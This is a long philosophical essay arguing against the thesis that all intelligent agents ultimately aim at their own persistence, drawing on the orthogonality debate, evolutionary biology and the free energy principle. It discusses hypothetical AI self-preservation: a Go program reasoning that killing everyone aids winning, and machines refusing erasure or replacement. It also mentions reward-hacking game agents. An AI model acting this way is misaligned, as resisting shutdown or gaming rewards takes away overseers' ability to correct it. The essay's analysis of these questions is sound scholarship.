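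A critic could still say that wanting a thing for its own sake makes an agent better at getting it. If so, agents that want resources or survival as final goals would outperform agents that want them as means, and all highly competent agents would be of the first kind. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers that every competent agent routinely handles long chains of means. To make paperclips on a grand scale, an agent has to find matter, which requires building probes, which requires laying rails for a cart of titanium. Very little of the thinking about rails depends on whether the final goal is paperclips or hoarding. Even if checking each step against the final goal took 5 per cent more effort, an agent could still do it. The argument doesn't address whether rivals that saved this effort would eventually outcompete it.

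Yudkowsky cites the enormous number of possible minds as one reason to expect that some want paperclips. By the same reasoning, some possible minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we wouldn't expect those to be good at engineering, so arguments like this may prove too much. Yudkowsky admits that the number of possible minds establishes very little to someone who already doubts the thesis. The argument from pay is stronger. A mind with the wrong arithmetic will keep making mistakes in its factories, but a mind that wants paperclips needs exactly the same facts about factories as one that wants money.

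### Swapping the ranking

We can apply all this directly to persistence. Imagine a planner built as the persistence thesis would have it. It has a *world model*, which predicts what might follow from each action, and a search procedure, which goes through the possible actions. It also has a ranking R, which scores each future by how much structured information survives in it. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected score:

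score(action) = sum, over all possible futures, of P(future, given the action) × R(future)

Suppose this planner runs an archive that is about to flood. If it sends the records away by lorry, there is an 80 per cent chance of saving 10 million pages and a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. If it instead feeds the steel shelving into a wire machine, it will save only the 2 million pages on the top floor but make 500,000 paperclips. The lorries score 8 million and the wire machine 2 million, so the planner sends the lorries.

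If we keep the same world model and search but replace R with a ranking that counts paperclips, the lorries score nothing and the wire machine scores 500,000, so the planner melts the shelves. It still gives the lorries an 80 per cent chance, and it plans as well as before. It would rescue the engineering drawings if it expected to need them to repair the wire machine. The two planners might therefore act alike much of the time, but they would differ when preserving information and making paperclips required different actions.

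If the ranking is what such a machine wants for its own sake, the swap refutes the claim that every possible agent already aims at persistence, because one exception is enough. Someone could just as easily put R back, so persistence is also a possible final goal. Freestone might answer that neither ranking is strictly a goal, because nothing has goals, but then the first planner doesn't have persistence as its goal either.

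If the new planner considered putting R back, it would predict that its future self would then make fewer paperclips, and it would leave its ranking alone. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that people would die if he took it. Bostrom does list situations in which an agent has reason to alter its own final goal, for example when others can inspect its goals and will deal only with agents they trust. If the planner's neighbours dealt only with machines that valued persistence, it might adopt that goal for the sake of a few paperclips. It would then be responding to its neighbours, and different neighbours could lead it to adopt a different goal.

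### Minds that may not come apart

The best reply to the swap is that it assumes a machine with separable parts. *Orthogonality is expensive* accepts that one can easily exchange the world model, the search procedure and the ranking in planners of this kind. But many systems that engineers train by reward have no such parts. Training produces a network that turns observations into actions more or less directly, without working through possible futures, and the network may learn only what mattered to the reward. If we had trained the archive machine this way, it might be superb with lorries and floodwater and know nothing about wire. It would have no ranking to replace, and it would be incompetent at its new task if we changed the reward.

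Engineers build systems that reuse what they have learned because planning everything afresh takes a great deal of computation. The discussion post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* calls this method *amortised*, since the system learns once and the computation spent on learning is spread over every later use. It gives large language models as an example, because they evaluate a function they have already learned instead of computing the best answer to a stated objective each time.

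This seriously weakens the idea that intelligence is a general ability that can be directed at any goal, but it weakens the orthogonality thesis much less. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where someone could construct a machine for any goal, from orthogonality at run time, where a finished machine could switch between goals. The difficulty lies with the second, because a machine that had to be ready for any goal would need to learn and store a vast amount that it might never use. A machine built only to make paperclips would avoid this problem. Its makers would have to train it on paperclips from the start, but it could then be as specialised and efficient as one trained to save records.

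The persistence thesis could be true only if it were possible to build an efficient machine that pursued persistence and impossible to build one that pursued anything else. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the view that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life. Mathematicians can already specify agents that keep any goal we give them, but these agents need impractical amounts of computing. A defender of the thesis has to argue that every way of reducing the computing works for persistence but fails for a goal like making paperclips. I know of no argument for that in the literature on either side.

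Heylighen takes the reply further, arguing that an intelligence needs values to tell it what is relevant because no machine can compute the consequences of everything it might do (the *frame problem*). Language models get their values from human writing along with their knowledge, so he thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. The frame problem does count against any machine that tried to apply the formula above to every possible future. But the woman who makes paperclips for the aliens can't trace every outcome either. She ignores most of the world and attends to wire because that is what pays. Her case suggests that what an agent wants shapes what it learns to notice, so there could be as many kinds of competence as there are things to want.

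Christiano, in his comments on the Arbital article, suspects a smaller difficulty. If a goal takes up only a minute fraction of a machine's storage, it can't guide the fine detail of what the machine does, so complicated goals may need at least slightly more work than simple ones. That would make the strong form false as Yudkowsky states it, since it allows no extra difficulty, but the weak form could still be true. In a toy model of a race between two projects, Christiano estimates that one that is 5 per cent less productive would still win about 48 per cent of the time, though its chances would be worse in a longer race.

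### What is possible and what is likely

These arguments don't establish which goals real machines will have. *If Anyone Builds It* states that any given method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. A paperclip maximiser might be possible but very unlikely, like a coin landing on its edge.

People on both sides can confuse what is possible with what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that some who warn about AI defend the modest claim that a dangerous goal is possible, then act as if they had shown that one is likely. Defenders of the persistence thesis could fairly make the same objection if someone used the swap to argue that machines won't come to value survival. But they can't answer the swap by pointing out that training might favour survival, because that concedes that other goals were possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power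 by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't *guarantee* that it will have any particular final goal.

To predict what goal a machine is likely to have, we need to know how it came about. Bostrom suggests that if competent designers choose a goal, we can expect the machine to have it, and that if someone copies a human brain into a computer, the copy may inherit human motives. Such a copy would probably value its own survival for the same reason its original did. A network that engineers train on human writing and then reward for pleasing its users doesn't fit either description neatly.

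Armstrong expected the range of likely goals to narrow with time. In the draft *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that the thesis holds partly because we don't yet know how anyone will build a superintelligence. As we learn how its makers will build it and what they will want from it, we should be able to rule out more possibilities. He thought that by the time the first superintelligence was about to be built, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" as a guide to what to expect. A machine with any goal would still be possible in theory, but the one about to exist would most likely have either the goal its designers intended or a particular goal they had given it by mistake.

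## Views on which intelligence limits goals without fixing them

Armstrong expected the range of likely goals to narrow as people learned who would build a superintelligence and how. Some writers think that intelligence itself narrows the range. They reject the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's goals can vary freely however intelligent it is, but few of them think that every intelligent agent ends up with the same goal. The persistence thesis can be true only if the orthogonality thesis is false, but refuting the orthogonality thesis would not be enough to show that all intelligent agents share one final goal.

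The mildest of these views accepts Bostrom's exceptions and gives them more weight. Lincoln Cannon's *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015) adds the example of a mind that might not remain intelligent for long because it urgently wants to annihilate its environment. Such exceptions favour survival slightly, but they exclude only goals that conflict with it, so a mind could still have a goal such as counting sand.

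### Goals that lose their meaning

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, argues that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't bring all agents to the same ones. She calls this the *obliqueness thesis*. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

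One of her reasons is that agents state their goals in terms of a model of the world, which changes as they learn. The problem goes back to de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its actions, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent replaces the model, the goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to decide what the goal now means before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

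*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven, and then discovers that there is no heaven. Suppose it can build either churches, which it expects to send 1,000 souls to heaven, or hospitals, which it expects to send 200 by giving people longer to repent. It builds churches. Now suppose new evidence lowers its estimate of the chance that heaven exists to one in a million. The expected number of souls saved falls to 0.001 for churches and 0.0002 for hospitals, so it still builds churches. The possibility that heaven doesn't exist has no effect on the choice, because in that case no souls reach heaven whatever the AI builds.

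The crisis comes when the AI adopts a new model that describes only particles and fields and has no entry for "soul" or "heaven". It can't score any future, because the thousand and the two hundred were counts of things the new model doesn't contain. If it treats every missing score as zero, all its options tie. If it looks for the nearest equivalent, it might count people who die at peace, people who live virtuously, or brains whose structure someone has recorded. These counts would lead to different plans, and the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

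The last choice would make the AI preserve structured information, but only because its earlier goal was to save souls. An agent that valued survival only as a means of saving souls loses that reason to survive when its goal collapses. It therefore need not fall back on survival, as a defender of the persistence thesis might say it will. It might want to survive until it had worked out what its goal meant, but survival would again be a means.

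A goal of persistence could face the same crisis. Taylor observes that people who have thought a lot about personal identity are more likely to reject the idea that staying the same person means keeping the same atoms. A machine that wanted to preserve its original atoms would have to reconsider that goal if, under its theory of physics, identical atoms could not be told apart.

Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate a goal from an old picture of the world into a new one. It would be easy if the new picture only added detail, like furniture added to a house plan. It is harder when the house turns out to have more rooms, connected differently, because we then have to distort one plan to fit the other. We could choose the translation that distorts least, but we would have to decide how to measure distortion, and she regards that decision as a preference that reason doesn't settle.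 She suspects that even paperclips are a concept for minds at about the human level, and would seem less natural to a much cleverer one.

*Natural Latents* (2025) offers part of a solution to the problem, and the lack of a full solution so far is only weak evidence that none exists. The paper gives conditions under which agents with different models are guaranteed to be able to translate a concept from one model to the other. Roughly, an agent must be able to work out the concept from either of two separate sets of observations, and once it knows the concept, it must be unable to learn anything more about one set from the other. Two printings of a novel with different misprints come close to meeting these conditions. We can recover the text from either copy, and once we know the text, we can't learn anything about the misprints in one copy from those in the other. Such concepts don't always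 exist, and the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately. A goal about paperclips might therefore survive a change in the agent's model of physics even if a goal about souls didn't. The same could be true of a goal about texts or genes, so this doesn't favor persistence over paperclips as a goal.

### Tidier goals

Taylor also argues that intelligence makes an agent's preferences more consistent. A muddled agent might prefer paperclips to staples, staples to tacks, and tacks to paperclips. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. A more intelligent agent would notice this and drop one of the three preferences, so intelligence does change what the agent wants. But dropping any of the three would solve the problem, and the agent's new favourite would depend on which one it dropped. None of these changes requires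 it to start valuing its own survival for its own sake.

Another of her arguments is that we can redescribe values as beliefs. Suppose one farmer thinks rain and sunshine equally likely and cares equally about her crop in both. A second thinks rain twice as likely as sunshine, but cares half as much about what happens if it rains. If R and S are the first farmer's scores for a plan in rain and in sunshine, the two calculate:

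first farmer: 1/2 × R + 1/2 × S

second farmer: 2/3 × (R/2) + 1/3 × S = 1/3 × R + 1/3 × S

The second farmer's totals are always two thirds of the first's, so the two choose the same plans. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because someone could reply that some beliefs, such as guesses about questions no evidence could settle, also stay fixed as an agent gets cleverer. She doubts that anyone could separate these beliefs neatly from the rest. Her argument also makes it harder to show that an agent's final goal is persistence, since the same behaviour could come from other values combined with other beliefs.

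Taylor guesses, very roughly, that the relationship between values and intelligence is about 3 degrees off the diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the figure would measure. Her view is close to the persistence thesis in that she expects values to nearly converge, but she doesn't expect them to converge on survival.

Taylor has since proposed judging an agent's intelligence by how well it tends to achieve the things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. An agent that wants to die as fast as possible does badly on this measure, and so does one too impatient to build up resources. A defender of the persistence thesis could say that an agent that wants to last should do well, though this is partly true by definition if staying in operation is one of the things measured. Taylor suggests other goals as especially intelligent. She imagines agents that know only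 Newton's physics and like to build varied and interesting arrangements of matter. Their taste for novelty would make them more likely than most to stumble on a quantum computer, which would give them a great deal of power. She guesses that the most intelligent goals involve valuing whatever increases intelligence in the universe, which is closer to Land's view that instrumental drives become ends than to a simple wish to survive.

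### Whether reflection would change a goal

Another argument is that a truly intelligent machine with a foolish goal would think about the goal and see that it was foolish. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021; the philosopher Michael Cannon, not Lincoln Cannon) distinguish *instrumental intelligence*, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from *general intelligence*, which can also ask which goals matter. A foot soldier looks for a good way to carry out an order, while a general has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a child may let the child win because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but see no good reason to accept it for general intelligence.

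Müller and Cannon accuse people who fear a superintelligence of using both notions at once. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. According to the usual warnings, it could work out "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it would supposedly never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can reason about things outside the game, such as its off switch, couldn't also question its goal of winning.

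The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins, so a more intelligent machine would be less likely to believe it.

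Häggström adds that a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the change by its present goal, like the planner that melted the archive's shelves, and would usually keep that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't take a broader view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier one.

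He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. Defenders of the persistence thesis argue in the same circular way if they say that a machine's real goal was persistence no matter what it did.

Humans seem to revise their final goals, and Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers two explanations for why a machine might not. Humans and AI systems may differ, since an AI may get its goals through processes independent of its reasoning. Or perhaps our final goals are basic biological drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. The second explanation would support the persistence thesis, at least for humans, because these drives keep us alive. But a hunger striker still feels the drive to eat and evidently wants something else more.

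Even if Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence would revise its goals, they give no reason to expect it to choose persistence. In their example, survival is only a means to winning at Go. They also think some arguments, such as evolutionary ones, favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate this view, but they allow that a superintelligence might reach it, so they evidently don't assume that reflection favours keeping things in existence.

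### Knowing what to ignore

If Heylighen is right about the frame problem, an intelligence without values could never begin to reflect on its goal. In support, he calculates that a chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences to consider, more than there are particles in the universe. A chatbot writing a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. No computer could score all of these, and outside games and texts there is no limit to what might happen next.

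An agent must therefore ignore almost everything, and Heylighen thinks its values determine what it pays attention to. Animals look out for food and danger and pay little attention to the background. He thinks a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never propose feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training, except perhaps commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment, would make that step plausible.

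The chess figures show that nobody can play by examining every possible game. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, plays at a superhuman level without doing so. It has learned which moves look promising for winning, a goal that has nothing to do with its survival. A program trained on the variant of chess in which players try to lose all their pieces would learn to pick out different moves. Heylighen himself says that about the only shortcut that works for problems in general is to keep moving towards whatever looks better nearby. An agent needs some estimate of value to do this, but that estimate could be based on almost any goal.

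Dung makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect a numerical reward under rules that its makers set. Engineers can train systems to do very well under almost any such rules, provided the rewards aren't too rare. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points, instead of playing as their makers intended. These systems have found what is relevant to a goal that nobody would think worth having. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from just any reward.

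Heylighen's argument might still work there. Perhaps an agent can learn enough about the world only if it has a varied set of values, and he thinks that an agent obsessed with one goal could fill only a very small niche. But if that is right, it also counts against an agent whose only final goal is persistence. He lists obstacles a paperclip maximiser would have to foresee, including termites, rust, earthquakes and computer viruses, and notes that replacing wood with metal to keep out termites creates a problem with rust. A machine that tried to calculate how to maximise its chances of survival would face much the same obstacles. So his argument counts against explicit maximisation, whether of paperclips or of survival, but does not settle which values an agent could learn to act on without calculating everything.

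### Changing goals to please or frighten others

An agent that judges every change by its present goal may still have a reason to give that goal up. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses, and promises to make and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The machine obeys because this leads to more paperclips. An offer to spare its life without making any paperclips would not give it this reason.

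Miller and colleagues describe more ordinary cases. An AI promises Alice a reward for treating it well, but once she has done so, it has no reason to keep the promise. Alice can foresee this, so she treats it badly. The AI would do better if it could make itself strongly dislike breaking promises and show her that it had. Similarly, if two agents have to agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, but two agents like that would both get nothing.

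Miller and colleagues think an AI will usually change its goal only if it expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly see its goal. Since a more intelligent AI will understand game theory better, its goals will come to depend partly on its intelligence. They take this to refute the orthogonality thesis if the thesis means that any goal can go with any level of intelligence *in every environment*, which isn't what Yudkowsky means by the strong form. They accept that almost any such combination is possible in some environment. For instance, an AI far more powerful than everyone around it could keep whatever goal it had.

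A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each comes to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks are worth losing every paperclip, so both agree. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. At the first change, it should have added a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal.

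These pressures push AIs' goals towards survival in only one of the environments that Miller and colleagues discuss. In that environment, many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, none can agree to limit the competition, and any that falls slightly behind dies. If devoting a larger share of its goal to influencing other agents brings an AI more resources, competition pushes that share close to 100%, leaving little for anything else the AI cares about. The survivors end up with nearly the same goal, one "optimized for survival".

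The authors acknowledge that the AIs might agree on a limit to p. They add that there may be no single best goal, since aggressive agents do well among passive ones but badly among one another, and a mixture of the two could be stable. They also think a former paperclip maximiser would probably still care a little about paperclips.

A more serious problem for the persistence thesis is that a goal can greatly help an agent survive without being a desire to survive. An AI wins allies by caring about not betraying them, and deters attackers by wanting revenge even when it would be ruinous. If it cared only about surviving, it would betray an ally whenever that was safer, and allies who could read its goal would know this. So on Miller and colleagues' assumptions, competition could favour agents that value some things above their own survival.

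### Convergence on moral truth

Others who reject orthogonality expect intelligence to lead to morality. Häggström says this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he grants that it would defeat his argument that a paperclip maximiser keeps its goal.

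The assumptions have respectable support. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. But he argues that internalism only limits what counts as a moral judgement. Someone could write excellent papers on ethics and feel no urge to behave well. An internalist would accept that such a person could exist, but deny that they sincerely make the judgements in the papers. A superintelligence could likewise reason well about ethics without being motivated to behave well.

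If the Tall Order did hold, the end point would be whatever morality requires, which might not be survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as it could into whatever form produces the most pleasure, which would not be human brains. Once it finished, it might have the same reason to convert itself.

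Häggström credits Armstrong with a way of comparing these views, which is to picture an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects, and to ask where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but at only one point if the Tall Order is true. There could also be a few stopping points, or none, in which case the goal would keep changing forever. The persistence thesis requires persistence to be the only stopping point. Even if there are fewer stopping points than Bostrom supposed, we would still need to know which ones remain.

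## Whether coming from survival makes survival the goal

An agent's history might single out persistence even if reflection doesn't. Freestone and Heylighen's arguments suggest two reasons to think that an agent wants survival for its own sake: all its goals depend on survival, and they all came from it. These reasons are different, because a machine built last week depends on survival as much as a bee does but has no ancestors whose survival could have shaped its goals.

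### Depending on survival

A violinist can breathe without playing but can't play without breathing, so breathing has the same priority over her music that Freestone gives survival over paperclips. That doesn't mean she plays the violin in order to breathe. If everything she needed in order to play were a final goal, her final goals would include breathing, having a heartbeat and living on a planet with an atmosphere.

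Some goals don't depend on the survival of the agent that has them. A father who buys life insurance wants his children to have money after his death, and he may well get what he wants. Survival is so useful because an agent is usually in the best position to achieve its own goals, but sometimes someone or something else can achieve them instead.

Suppose a paperclip machine can carry on and make 90 more paperclips, or let its owners erase it and install a better machine that will make 100. If the machine wants only paperclips, it accepts erasure, because 100 is more than 90. If it wants only to survive, it refuses, and would refuse a million. A machine that wants both compares two scores:

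carrying on = 90 + v

accepting erasure = N

Here N is the number of paperclips the replacement will make, and v is the value, in paperclips, that the machine places on its own survival for its own sake. The owners can find v by raising the offer until the machine accepts. If it refuses every offer up to 130 and accepts anything higher, v is 40. This is the same quantity as the excess sacrifice in the example of the locked door, and it is zero for a machine that values survival only as a means. If every agent's only final goal were its own survival, v would not be finite for any agent, so one that accepted erasure for 131 paperclips would be enough to show that survival is one goal among several.

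A machine that places no value on its survival may still demand extra paperclips before it accepts a replacement, because it doubts that the replacement will work. Suppose the machine would make 90 paperclips itself, and thinks there is only an 80 per cent chance that the replacement will work and that it will otherwise make nothing. An offer of 100 is then worth 80 to the machine, and it will hold out for more than 112.5, since 0.8 × 112.5 = 90. An observer who didn't know about this doubt would wrongly conclude that the machine values its survival at 22.5 paperclips.

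If the replacement runs the same program with the same goal, a machine that wants to survive might regard it as a continuation of itself and accept. Suppose instead that the replacement wants staples, and makes the 100 paperclips only because the owners give it staples in return. A machine that wants only paperclips would still accept, even though its body, program and goal would all disappear. The defender therefore can't claim that this machine is preserving its goal, as they did for the machine in the scrapyard example.

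Freestone could point out that machines that accept such offers won't last long. That may matter a great deal where many machines compete, but it concerns which machines remain, and a machine that accepts still achieves its goal.

### Coming from survival

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split the question of why an animal behaves as it does into four questions, which biologists usually group under Mayr's two headings, proximate and ultimate. Suppose a child reaches for a slice of cake. The proximate questions are what mechanism moves her and how it developed as she grew up, and the answers involve taste buds, hunger and past birthdays. The ultimate questions are how a sweet tooth helps an animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved, and the answers involve calories and fruit-eating ancestors. The child's wish for cake is part of the mechanism. Calories help explain why there are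 children who wish for cake, though she may never have heard of them.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as executors of adaptations, not maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because of what it did in past environments, and an organism keeps using it whether or not it still has that effect. Eating whatever tasted sweet gave children useful food when ripe fruit was the sweetest thing available, but the same habit damages their teeth when they can get sweets from a supermarket. A maximiser of fitness would lose interest in sweets on learning that they did more harm than good, but most children don't.

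Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that even if the members of a population act, on average, so as to pass on as many genes as possible, we can infer little from this about any one of them, because its behaviour depends on its own history. They add that an organism that worked out each step from its effect on fitness would probably behave quite unlike any real one. Selection wouldn't produce such an organism because an animal has to decide what to eat long before it is clear how many descendants it will leave, whereas it can detect a bitter taste at once.

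In *Pattern, Persist*, an essay written with an AI agent, Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) accept that nobody gave a bacterium its objective. The surviving lineages are those whose objectives happened to work. They conclude that such an objective is ultimately "a proxy for the persistence of the pattern itself". But a proxy normally stands in for something that somebody wants. A school may use exam marks as a proxy for learning, while a pupil cares only about the marks. Evolution has no equivalent of the school, because selection has no goals, and an animal is like the pupil in that it pursues the objective itself rather than the persistence of the pattern.

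The best argument that a creature's origins determine what it wants comes from philosophers who hold that evolutionary history determines what a mental state is about. Ruth Millikan developed a theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves, including a pellet. On this kind of theory, the signal in its eye is still about food, because the signal helped the frog's ancestors by leading them to food. If this is right, perhaps evolutionary history can also determine what a desire is for.

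Even so, the answer wouldn't be survival. A heart's function is to pump blood and a kidney's is to filter it, though we have both because they helped our ancestors survive. If every organ's function were survival, a failing heart and a failing kidney would be failing at the same thing. By the same reasoning, thirst is for getting water and a fear of heights is for avoiding falls. Under a theory that infers goals from origins, an animal therefore has many particular goals. A language model, whose training strengthened the answers that people liked, would presumably have a goal to do with being liked. Freestone seems to leave room for this, since he thinks we are safe from rogue AI as long as the tasks we give it are unconnected to its own survival and reproduction.

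### Bees, salmon and people

A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her abdomen. Biologists explain this behavior by the genes she shares with the hive. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for stinging can spread if the extra relatives it produces outweigh the offspring the bee loses, each weighted by its relatedness to her. Suppose a worker who never stings leaves 0.01 sons on average, and that her sting lets the colony raise 0.1 more queens. Her relatedness to a son is 0.5, and to a sister about 0.3, since a queen mates with many drones. The gain is then roughly 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and the loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the gene spreads.

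This shows that evolution can produce an animal that doesn't put its own survival first. It doesn't show that the bee prefers the hive to her own life, since she very likely has no idea that stinging will kill her.

Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to spawn, live off their own tissues, and die soon afterwards. The physician Oswald Robertson reported in 1961 that kokanee salmon he had castrated before they matured lived years beyond their normal span. So the process of reproducing kills salmon whose bodies could have lasted longer.

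Sex without children, the case that Freestone's reader raised, is stronger because people who use contraception know what they are doing. A biologist may understand that she has a sex drive because it spread her ancestors' genes, and still take the pill. If her final goal were the persistence of her genes, this knowledge would give her a reason to stop. Having a small family may be a strategy for some parents, who can do more for each of two children and may have more descendants in the end. But that doesn't explain people who choose to have no children and don't devote themselves to their nieces and nephews either.

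Freestone's reply about the salmon, that its genes persist, also works for the bee, though not for the childless biologist. But we asked what the bee wants, and this reply only identifies which genes benefit from what she does. A gene doesn't predict the results of different actions and choose between them, so it doesn't have goals in the sense that a paperclip machine does. Calling a gene selfish is a metaphor for the fact that some variants spread.

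An animal's genes also do not form a single unit that it could preserve. A salmon passes on half its genes to each of its young, so a descendant ten generations later gets on average only (1/2)^10, or about a thousandth, of its genome through that line. Some genes also spread in ways that make others less likely to be passed on. A male mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype may pass it to 90 per cent or more of his young, instead of half. Yet mice with two copies often die before birth, and males that survive with two are sterile. If the mouse's goal is whatever helps its genes to last, it has at least two conflicting goals.

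### What the thesis has to rule out

We could still call persistence the goal in all these cases if we defined what persists broadly enough. Then the bee preserves her hive, and the biologist preserves her way of life. The machine that makes way for an agent that values staples preserves the design of the paperclip. If it had instead melted down every paperclip in the building, we could say it was preserving a tidy factory. Anything an agent tries to bring about has some structure, so once we know what it did, we can always describe it as protecting some pattern.

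If "its information" means whatever the agent ranks highest, then the thesis means only that agents pursue what they pursue, and it no longer contradicts the orthogonality thesis. A machine that counted sand would also be preserving its information, namely the count.

Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts unread, so he seems to have wanted to destroy a good deal of structured information. A defender of the thesis can say that he was protecting a different pattern, such as his reputation. That may be true, but if the defender would have given the same explanation had Kafka begged Brod to publish everything, we can't learn anything about Kafka from it.

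Evolutionary biologists have faced a similar charge since the nineteenth century. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) recounts this history while making the charge against a theory of language processing. If fitness simply means reproductive success, "survival of the fittest" means that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Karl Popper concluded in 1974 that natural selection was a "metaphysical research programme" and not a testable theory, though he later changed his mind. Biologists avoid this circularity by working out what makes a variant fit before they count its offspring. From the colour of the ground and the eyesight of the birds, we can predict that the brown beetles will spread, and the prediction would fail if the green ones took over.

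Defenders of the persistence thesis likewise have to name the pattern in advance, without consulting the agent's preferences, and state whether copies of it count. The thesis would then rule out any well-informed agent that knowingly accepts a worse chance of that pattern persisting in exchange for more of anything else. If the pattern is the agent's own program, a machine that lets its owners erase it for the sake of ten extra paperclips is a counterexample. If the pattern is the agent's genes, the biologist on the pill is one. A defender could instead claim only that persistence always carries *some* weight for its own sake. That would still rule out any agent that gives its survival no such weight, but it makes persistence one final goal among many.

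Ruffini and Castaldo show how hard it is to identify the pattern that is supposed to persist. They apply the imperative "Pattern, persist" to bacteria, brains and companies, and tentatively to the whole biosphere. But patterns at different levels conflict. When a cancer cell divides without limit, its lineage thrives until it kills the body. Ruffini and Castaldo answer that what matters is which combinations of agents persist together, as a predator and its prey may do. That is a reasonable test of an ecosystem, but it doesn't describe the goal of an individual predator.

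### The free energy principle

A theory that began in neuroscience seems to offer the precision that the thesis lacks. Karl Friston holds that whatever persists behaves as if it were minimising surprise. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argued that life is an "inevitable and emergent property" of a broad class of random systems, and that the inner parts of such a system will appear to model their surroundings and act on them to preserve the system's integrity.

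The argument for this *free energy principle* starts from what it is for a thing to last. A living body keeps returning to a small range of all the states that its matter could be in. Its temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37°C. We can give each state x a probability p(x), according to how much of the time the body spends in it, and define the surprise of the state as

surprise(x) = −ln p(x)

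Surprise here measures how improbable a state is, whether or not anyone feels surprised. A state the body is in half the time has a surprise of about 0.7, while a fever present a thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 6.9. A thing keeps its average surprise low by staying in its usual states, and if it drifts into ever stranger ones, it soon stops being that kind of thing.

The next step is to draw a boundary around the thing. A *Markov blanket* is a set of states that separates inside from outside statistically. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the inside tells us nothing further about the outside. A cell's blanket might be its membrane, which includes sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the cell, and active states, through which the cell affects its surroundings. Friston treats the inside as encoding a guess about what is outside. *Free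 energy* adds the error in this guess to the surprise:

free energy = surprise + mismatch between the guess and the best estimate available

The mismatch can't be negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprise, and keeping free energy low keeps surprise low. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that its sensations match what it expects.

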